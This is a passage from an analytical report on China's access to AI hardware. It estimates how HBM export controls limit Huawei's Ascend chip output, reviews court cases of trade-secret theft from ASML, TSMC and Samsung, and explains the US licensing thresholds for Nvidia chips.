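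These tests would probably have caught the Sophgo order, because a company headquartered in China cannot be an authorized designer and a die with around 44 billion transistors is well over the new limit. But the tests are better at detecting AI chips than at detecting orders placed on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switch chips and server processors from TSMC, some of them made at 5 nanometres. A server processor without HBM could have few enough transistors to pass the test. Selling it to Huawei would still be illegal, but the foundry would have to find out who the real buyer was.

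### Why memory became the limit

SMIC can now make more processor dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. SMIC's goal is 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei is also building its own fabs, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

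HBM is harder to get because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced a control on HBM exports to China, which also covers memory made in South Korea. Suppliers had to comply fully by 31 December.

Chinese companies had expected the ban for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. An Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million processors. Samsung had failed to win Western AI chip makers as customers for this memory, and Chinese companies were ready to buy it. About 7 million of Samsung's stacks, more than half of the 13 million, arrived in the month between the announcement and the deadline, so an immediate ban would have been much more effective.

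Some HBM still reaches China illegally. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that smugglers exploit a gap in how the rules treat memory already packaged with a processor. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in the year to November 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence of scarcity than of the size of the trade.

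Prices for finished processors have also risen. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the Ascend 950DT, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, as CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports. The memory shortage is worldwide, so export controls are only part of the reason for the increases.

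### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT is the Chinese company most likely to replace the Korean suppliers. It has three DRAM fabs, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month. It has caught up quickly in ordinary memory, which Patel and colleagues attribute to strong engineers, recruitment from the three leading memory makers, and help from foreign toolmakers. South Korean prosecutors also allege that it received Samsung's secrets.

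China has made less progress with HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make it in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei and of the newer HBM3E to several chip designers, and limited production of HBM3E was due by the end of the year. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70 per cent of SK Hynix's, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production.

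CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly. Its gross margin on its main business was almost 85 per cent in the first half of 2026 because prices for ordinary DRAM were high. A wafer switched to HBM, with three-quarters of the output faulty, could easily earn less. The Chinese state may want the switch more than CXMT's shareholders do.

The supplier states have not fully cut CXMT off from chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that the company was still not on the Entity List, had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and could buy from Japan the equipment for making the vertical links in HBM.

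### Which input limits Huawei in 2026

Huawei's output depends on whichever input runs out first:

processors = the smaller of (good processor dies ÷ dies per processor) and (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per processor) × packaging yield

The Ascend 950DT has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI assumes that the version Huawei is making in 2026 has four HBM stacks, each with eight memory dies. To see what China could make without foreign memory, suppose SMIC uses only a tenth of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month for Huawei's AI processors, and 40 per cent of the processor dies work, the yield given earlier for the processors SMIC makes for Huawei.

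SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI counts only a quarter of a year's output at that rate, or 90,000 wafers, because CXMT reaches it only in December and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 per cent of these wafers, plus all of XMC's output, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's. An HBM die measures about 120 square millimetres, and the middle of the yield range reported by Tom's Hardware is 25 per cent.

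| Step | Processor dies from SMIC | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Huawei in the year | 72,000 | 76,500 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 143 | 528 |
| Yield | 40% | 25% |
| Good dies | 4.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Dies per processor | 2 | 32 |
| Processors, after 80% packaging yield | 1.65 million | 250,000 |

Memory clearly limits production, since a tenth of SMIC's capacity would make more than six times as many processors as the domestic HBM could serve. At a memory yield of 20 or 30 per cent, there would still be enough HBM for only about 200,000 or 300,000 processors.

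Epoch AI's own median estimate for processors with domestic HBM is 240,000. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. All three calculations use SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and they may all be too high. Tom's Hardware found no volume production in November. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, expected large-scale supply of systems based on the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

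### Where the other processors get their memory

Huawei will make far more than 250,000 processors in 2026, because it has other memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
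| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the HBM shortage. A language model first processes the user's prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. The first stage needs a lot of calculation but less movement of data, so a processor with slow memory can still do it well. Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage and saves its faster HBM for the 950DT. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT's. Huawei and Tom's Hardware both call the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this because the memory sits too far from the processor dies in a purported photograph.

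The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI derived it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative. If a 24-gigabyte stack instead cost $4,000, or about $167 per gigabyte, the four stacks in one 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the card's price.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

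Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times Huawei's number. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Its output would match the computing power of 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and Huawei's would match 880,000. Huawei would produce 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

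Much of even that small share depends on foreign memory. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s of both kinds contribute roughly 540,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 910Cs supply the remaining 340,000. The processors with foreign memory, which are the 910Cs and the 950DTs that use smuggled HBM, provide about 43 per cent of Huawei's compute. Those with Chinese HBM provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output.

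Other estimates for 2026 differ mainly in the memory that they count:

| Estimate | Made or reported by | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
| Huawei's plan in 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line |
| Huawei's expectation | Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million units |
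| All sources of memory | Epoch AI | 1.5 million units |

The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) repeats the Bloomberg figures. With two dies per processor, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 processors, so some of the disagreement comes from counting dies instead of finished processors.

A rough check against Huawei's expected revenue suggests that 1.5 million may be somewhat high. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware put the company's expected revenue from AI processors at about $12 billion. At the prices quoted early in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would already bring in about $12.5 billion, without any 950DTs. Large customers presumably pay less than the quoted prices, though prices have risen since.

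The processors' performance in use also differs from comparisons on paper. UDN reports that, in figures published by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the 950DT achieves 30 to 40 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's B200 when answering users, and slightly outperforms the H200. That is better than Epoch AI's figures would suggest. Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one model on Ascend processors, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

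The shortage has also made Huawei's products less competitive on price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and found that Nvidia's B300, at $40,000, offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300's advantage is more than sixfold. Chinese customers are still waiting for chips, and some companies that turned to Ascend after a new round of American chip controls in November 2026 had to accept delivery in the second half of 2027. Xu said that Ascend supply fell far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei therefore had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*.

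The effect of the HBM control can be gauged from an estimate by Patel and colleagues that, without a memory shortage, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. By Epoch AI's conversion, that would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but it would have more than four times the compute that Epoch AI now expects.

### After the stockpile

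Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of HBM in 2026. Huawei's output would then depend on CXMT, smuggling and slower memory. Using only Chinese HBM, the company could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, the figure for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, still well below what Nvidia would make in 2028.

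By 2028, memory supply would explain less of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, and processor performance would explain more. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9. SMIC cannot match TSMC's newer processes without EUV machines, so lithography controls would become more important as the control on memory weakens.

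Huawei describes a faster recovery. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei's published plans specify 288 gigabytes of its own HBM for the Ascend 960, though it has not said who makes that memory. But The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that the 960DT would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to obtain that memory themselves. If that is right, the chip's design is ahead of the production of Huawei's own memory.

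Huawei will describe its own HBM design at a chip conference in 2027. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the design joins whole wafers directly instead of using the usual vertical links through the silicon. This requires very precise alignment and could lower yields. Austria's EV Group makes the wafer bonders for this work, and Epoch AI lists them among the tools that export controls do not cover.

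## Theft of trade secrets from ASML, TSMC and Samsung

A country that cannot buy advanced chipmaking machines or memory can try to steal the knowledge of how to make them. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, argued that this makes the suppliers of AI hardware targets as well as AI developers. A state's hackers may break into a supplier to reach its customers, or to copy designs for products that an export ban stops the state from buying. Ladish and Heim thought it extremely difficult to protect a complex AI project from a state, and considered people the weakest part of most systems.

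In the thefts from ASML, TSMC and Samsung with the fullest court records, employees took trade secrets to a new employer or gave them to former colleagues.

### ASML's mask software and XTAL

When a chip's features are smaller than the wavelength of the light used to print them, the printed shapes differ from those on the mask. Optical proximity correction (OPC) software calculates how to distort the mask so that the intended shapes are printed on the wafer. The software brought in less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue, but an ASML executive testified that a chip printed without it would not work.

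Zongchang Yu, an engineer who left ASML in 2012, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley in January 2014 and Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing a month later, according to an account of the case carried by CSET. XTAL hired engineers from ASML's OPC division, who assured their managers that they would be working on something unrelated. When one of them, Song Lan, resigned in August 2015, ASML examined his computer and found that he had already been working for XTAL and had copied ASML files to a hard drive. Lan testified that he took the source code by accident while backing up his email.

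Another engineer, Wanyu Li, copied all 2 million lines of the OPC source code. ASML's forensic experts testified that he put part of it on a server that about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang could use. Li admitted breaking the drive's circuit board before he handed the drive over as evidence.

ASML sued and won after a trial in California in 2018. The court ordered XTAL to pay $845 million, but XTAL filed for bankruptcy protection and ASML considers the money uncollectable. In a criminal case, Li pleaded guilty to a felony and received seven months of electronic monitoring, and Lan pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received 90 days of community service. Yu had left for China by the time police went to arrest him in May 2019. No court has convicted him, and he went on to run Dongfang with ample support from the Chinese government.

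Whether the Chinese government took part in the theft is still disputed. ASML's lawyers told the court that it was a plot to get technology for that government, but the judge told them to keep to their allegations against XTAL. A few months later, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, rejected the idea of a national conspiracy and blamed "a handful of our own employees" who wanted to enrich themselves. China was ASML's third-largest market at the time, which gave the company a reason to play the matter down. Nick Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, said that many companies go to great lengths to hide thefts from the public and their shareholders. There have probably been more thefts than are publicly known.

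### Data from ASML in China, and the intrusions at NXP and Nvidia

In 2023 ASML reported that a former employee in China had stolen data about its lithography machines from an internal system for managing product information. This account comes from ASML, not from a court finding. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference* counts the incident as one of several insider thefts at the company since 2015.

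After reports about China's EUV prototype, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, accused the Chinese government of stealing ASML's intellectual property by hacking. China's foreign ministry and Huawei rejected the accusation. ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage* calls it political rather than legal, because a legal accusation would require the Netherlands to prove that the hackers acted on China's instructions or under its control. The prototype is weak evidence of hacking, since former ASML engineers and second-hand parts could account for much of it.

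Dutch intelligence agencies say that spies backed by the Chinese state entered the network of NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and bank cards. ABI Research dates the intrusion to 2023, but that appears to be when it became public. In November 2023, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the hackers had been inside from late 2017 until early 2020. NXP does not make frontier AI chips, so the case is better evidence of how long a skilled intruder can go unnoticed than of any loss of AI hardware.

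A group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia in 2022. Ladish and Heim thought the attackers probably relied heavily on manipulating people, and saw early hints that some were teenagers. They worried that the stolen designs could help less cautious companies make more powerful AI chips. But a design is of limited use without a foundry that can manufacture it, and TSMC is unlikely to knowingly copy its own customer's chip. SMIC might, but it would have to redraw the circuit for its older process.

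### The leak of TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC, where he investigated why dies fail, before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues for confidential data, including data on the etching machines in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. According to the Taipei Times (2026), he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and supply more of them for TSMC's advanced production.

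The engineers opened files on their work laptops so that Chen Li-ming could photograph the screen, or sent him photographs they had taken. 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案定讞！前工程師陳力銘判關10年 陳韋傑不認罪判關6年*, a Taiwanese news report, says that they met in TSMC's conference rooms, in a pub and at two of the engineers' homes. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that one of the engineers, Chen Wei-chieh, was not authorised to open the database and used an unwitting colleague's account. The files he passed on concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres.

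TSMC's monitoring eventually flagged unusual access to the files, and the company went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, almost two years after the first request. Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdicts on 27 April 2026:

| Defendant | What the court found | Sentence | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Obtained the secrets, in five offences | 10 years | Final |
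| Chen Wei-chieh | Supplied the 14-angstrom files | 6 years | Final |
| Wu Ping-chun | Supplied files | 3 years | Final |
| Ko Yi-ping | Supplied files | 2 years | Final |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted the photographs | 10 months, suspended | Under appeal |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), suspended on conditions | Final |

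Wu and Ko received shorter terms because they confessed and TSMC forgave them in writing, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying information but denied that he meant it for use outside Taiwan, according to a Reuters report in HotNews.ro's *Ani grei de închisoare pentru ingineri care au furat secrete*. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected his appeal and Chen Li-ming's on 30 July. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary pleaded guilty and did not appeal. It avoids the fine if it pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million within a year.

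Tokyo Electron says that neither it nor its subsidiary took part in the theft as an organisation, but investigators found TSMC's secrets, including chemical processes and manufacturing technology below 14 nanometres, in the subsidiary's cloud storage. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and Tokyo Electron.

The leak did not weaken the supplier states as a group, because Tokyo Electron is based in one of them. But it put TSMC's most valuable files in another company's storage, where TSMC could no longer monitor who opened them. Toolmakers visit every large fab and know its engineers, so they are an obvious route for leaks, whoever receives the secrets.

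Taiwanese prosecutors have since brought a case that does involve China. On 20 July 2026 they indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network linked to the Chinese military. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

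### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

The Samsung case is more relevant to AI hardware because the secrets went to CXMT, which Huawei needs in order to replace foreign HBM. The secrets concerned an 18-nanometre DRAM process. Samsung's instructions for the process, called the Process Recipe Plan, specified the equipment, materials and method for each of about 620 steps.

In September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the specifications by hand onto 12 pages and carried them out of the company. Park has not stood trial and is the subject of an Interpol notice. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that a colleague surnamed Jeon, who joined CXMT the same year and oversaw its equipment purchases, used the specifications there. A Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026, and the High Court reduced the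 term to five in October. CXMT had paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years.

The courts have also convicted Kim, another former Samsung employee, who led the first phase of development at CXMT. He received seven years in prison in February 2025 and six on appeal, but the Supreme Court then ordered a retrial. In April 2026 the retrial court sentenced him to six years and four months and fined him 200 million won, although prosecutors had asked for 20 years. A former Samsung executive surnamed Yang and the former heads of teams for eight key processes are still on trial.

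Jeon denied everything at first, then confessed during the appeal. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that Jeon admitted the process CXMT used was Samsung's. Jeon also testified that David Wang, CXMT's chief executive at the time, had demanded Samsung's recipes from Korean employees in late 2016 and threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused. The High Court counted Jeon's testimony in a related case as a reason for leniency, so Jeon had something to gain from testifying. The account of Wang's threat comes from one witness, and no court has ruled on it, but the conviction means the court accepted that CXMT had used Samsung's technology.

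Prosecutors allege that CXMT drew up a wider plan, "Project Hefei", around August 2016, two months after its founding, according to leaked court documents reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. By their account, CXMT planned to obtain the recipe by September, recruit key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and produce 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

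### Drawings, recipes and experience

Stolen knowledge comes in at least three forms. Designs, including circuit drawings and source code, describe a finished product. Process recipes list the steps for making a product and the machines and materials used in each. Engineers' experience includes knowing which approaches failed and how to find the cause when dies start coming out defective.

| What changed hands | Original developer | Newcomer |
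|---|---|---|
| Source code and engineers (XTAL) | 10 years and $100 million, according to ASML | 2 years |
| Recipe and engineers (CXMT) | No comparable figure | 10 months planned for development, 23 months to production |
| Engineers and salvaged parts (China's EUV prototype) | 17 years from prototype to volume production | 3 to 5 years hoped for |

None of these figures isolates the effect of theft. ASML's lawyers supplied the comparison with XTAL to win damages, and XTAL's lawyer insisted that the company had never used the code Li stole. Any company also develops a product faster once another has proved that it works. The eight years that XTAL apparently saved are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of the theft.

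Source code is the most valuable kind of design information to steal, because a copy of it is most or all of the product. XTAL, for example, won a $27 million contract to supply Samsung with OPC software in January 2016, only two years after its founding. A stolen drawing of an EUV mirror is much less useful, since polishing and coating the mirror are the hard parts. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors accused another former Samsung executive of stealing blueprints to build a copy of an entire chip plant in China, which he denied, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. Such blueprints would help with the building, which is easier to replace than the process inside it.

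CXMT's early history suggests that a written recipe helps even experienced engineers a great deal. The court documents describe a first attempt at 18-nanometre chips in August 2016 that relied on what its engineers remembered. If Project Hefei is genuine, the company still wanted the written recipe a month later, presumably because nobody can remember the settings for 620 steps. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports testimony that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research. If a newcomer would have needed four years to develop the process on its own, which is only a guess, the planned ten-month schedule would have saved about three years.

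CXMT announced its first volume production in September 2019, three years after Park's alleged theft and about a year later than planned. The recipe could shorten development, but CXMT still had to install the machines, train operators and raise its yield.

A recipe is also much more useful to a company that can buy the machines listed in it. CXMT could buy them in 2016, and the stolen document in effect showed it what to order. TSMC's 2-nanometre files would help SMIC much less, because the process depends on EUV machines that SMIC does not have. Export controls on machines therefore make stolen recipes less useful. Stolen recipes also weaken the controls, because a good recipe helps a company get more out of each machine it can still buy.

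Recipes also go out of date. South Korean authorities said the leak helped pave the way for Chinese HBM, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). That is plausible, but an 18-nanometre DRAM recipe from 2016 does not cover how to stack and connect the dies. Ten years later, most of CXMT's HBM3E is still faulty, and Huawei's processors with Chinese HBM add very little compute compared with Nvidia's. Even if CXMT could not have made any of that memory without Samsung's recipe, the theft has so far had a small effect on the balance of compute. The effect will grow if CXMT's yields improve.

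Experience probably stays useful longest, because an engineer who knows why a step failed at 18 nanometres has a better chance of fixing it at the next node. It is also the hardest to protect, because a company can own a document but usually cannot stop a former employee from using general skills. CXMT would have benefited from recruiting Korean engineers even if they had taken no documents.

So Ladish and Heim's argument holds best for software and for mature processes whose machines can be bought. In lithography, theft has helped China start developing a replacement machine but has not yet produced one.

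### Checking suppliers and their machines

Chipmakers first tightened their security mainly to keep production running. In August 2018 a computer virus stopped several of TSMC's fabs, and the company needed three days to recover about 80 per cent of the affected equipment. TSMC estimated the loss at nearly $84 million. A spokesperson said the virus had arrived on a new tool, according to Manufacturing Dive.

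Fabs then began to inspect incoming machines and examine their suppliers. A supplier typically fills in a security questionnaire and submits to an outside scan for weaknesses. SEMI, the industry's trade association, published E187, a security standard for fab equipment that TSMC now writes into its contracts. Independent certifiers such as Bureau Veritas assess whether a machine complies. An industry consortium has also replaced the fabs' separate questionnaires with a common one, which reduces the work for small suppliers.

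These measures make it harder for an intruder to enter a fab through a machine. They would have done little to stop Chen Li-ming, who relied on friends with laptops. To address his case, a supplier audit would have to check what customer information the supplier's sales staff hold, where they got it and who can open it. Tokyo Electron says it has agreed with TSMC on stronger protection of trade secrets, and the court gave its subsidiary credit for preventive steps. A toolmaker probably worries more about losing TSMC's orders than about a fine of $4.8 million.

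### What the law can reach

Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has given special protection to "national core key technologies", which include chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, as ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026) explains. Obtaining such secrets for use abroad is a national security offence, even if the foreign user is a friendly company. An employer that fails to supervise its staff can also be guilty, and Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was the first company convicted under the Act. Chen received ten years in prison in Taiwan, whereas Li received seven months of monitoring in California for taking the entire source code of ASML's OPC software.

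South Korea treats advanced memory processes as national core technology, and in February 2026 its Supreme Court widened criminal liability for industrial espionage. The Netherlands has passed a law that makes cyber espionage a crime and extends earlier rules on leaking sensitive information. It applies to anyone on Dutch territory, whatever their nationality, but it can punish only individuals, not the state that sent them.

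Criminal law deters people who expect to stay in the country, but it is much less effective against someone like Yu, who moved to Beijing and appeared on the reviewing stand at a military parade, or Park, whom South Korea has been unable to try. Jeon's prison term does not oblige CXMT to give up the process, but the supplier states can still penalise the company by refusing it equipment. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act would do this, though as part of a broader policy and not as a punishment for theft.

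### Vetting, divided knowledge and their costs

In 2026 The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, a higher rating than it gave shipping and aerospace. Benedetta Girardi and Hans Horan wrote the study for a network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the standard Dutch certificate of conduct does not cover what an applicant did outside the EU or whom they know there. Many of the industry's engineers come from outside the EU, so the certificate may cover only a small part of their lives.

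Girardi and Horan propose that each company identify its most important secrets and closely vet the staff with direct access to them, including whether someone could bribe or blackmail them. Junior recruits and contractors would face lighter checks.

A made-up example shows why tiers make sense. Suppose that 10 of a company's 40,000 employees would steal secrets, and that a check flags 90 per cent of such people but also 5 per cent of honest ones. If the company checks everyone, it flags 9 would-be thieves and about 2,000 honest employees, so only about one flagged person in 220 is a real threat. Now suppose it checks only the 2,000 people with access to its key secrets, who include 5 of the 10 would-be thieves. It then flags four or five of them and about 100 honest employees, so about one flagged person in 23 is a real threat. Most flags are still false, so a flag can justify a conversation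 or closer monitoring but hardly a dismissal.

The known offenders would also have been hard to pick out in advance. Jeon had spent almost three decades at Samsung, and Wu and Ko were helping an old colleague. Screening by Chinese nationality or origin would have missed the South Koreans at Samsung and been no help against the Taiwanese engineers at TSMC. At ASML, it would have cast suspicion on many honest people along with the few who joined XTAL.

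Dutch anti-discrimination law forbids policies that screen only Chinese nationals, and there are also practical reasons to avoid them. Chip companies are short of engineers, and a company that treats its Chinese staff as suspects will lose some of them to the employers it fears most, those in China, which have offered large signing bonuses. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended the China Initiative, its campaign to prosecute espionage and theft, after critics said it had unfairly cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Criteria that apply to everyone, such as access, debts, undeclared outside work and pressure from a foreign government, fit the known cases better. Lan, for example, was working for ASML and XTAL at the same time.

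Companies can also divide the knowledge so that no employee sees all of it. One person could take Samsung's recipe in notes because a single document covered the whole process. But a fault at one step may show up only hundreds of steps later, so some engineers must see the whole sequence, and those are the engineers a rival would want. A rival with enough money can also hire from every group, which is roughly what CXMT did if the charges against Yang and the eight team leaders are true.

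Restricting access to information also slows legitimate work. TSMC raises its yield by letting engineers compare data across process steps, and it needs toolmakers to know how their machines behave in its process. Chen Li-ming sought this kind of information. If TSMC had shared more of it with Tokyo Electron under contract, he would have had less reason to ask his friends for it, though TSMC would have had to trust the company with it. ASML and Zeiss could not have developed their optics together without a similar exchange.

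Monitoring who opens which files hinders cooperation less, and TSMC discovered its leak this way. However, it works slowly and cannot detect someone who copies a page by hand from a document they are allowed to read. Ladish and Heim recommend training and background checks along with technical controls. A commenter on their post doubted that any company could keep out a state without another state's help, and pointed out that even the CIA and the NSA have failed to catch every mole.

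## Nvidia's chips after sale

A finished Nvidia server can run AI models as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas a stolen chipmaking recipe takes years to turn into chips. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, while ASML's most advanced lithography machines weigh 180 tons, and Nvidia sells AI chips by the million. The supplier states therefore need some control over exported chips as well as over the factories that make them. The United States has tried to gain this control by limiting which chips Nvidia may sell to China, prosecuting smugglers and, since November 2026, limiting who may rent the chips abroad.

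### Which chips need a licence

American rules define a controlled AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Under BIS's *Implementation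 of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from dividing a powerful processor into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit.

A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, or at a density of 3.2 if the TPP is at least 1,600. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below both limits:

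| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 22 | Not allowed |

The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than the H100's. This made the H20 good at generating answers for users, though it was weak at training models.

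### The H20 and H200 in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its American competitor AMD sell chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China would not accept degraded chips.

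President Trump then allowed sales of the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times the H20's. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January let officials license exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of that chip's shipments to users in the United States. Sellers had to show that the exports would not take foundry capacity away from American orders, and buyers had to keep out unauthorised remote users. The law firm Pillsbury notes that an independent laboratory in the United States also had to test a sample of each batch. Sending the chips through the United States allowed the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff on those made in Taiwan.

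Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that it had stopped selling the licensed H200. According to Eastland, the company had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October but told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

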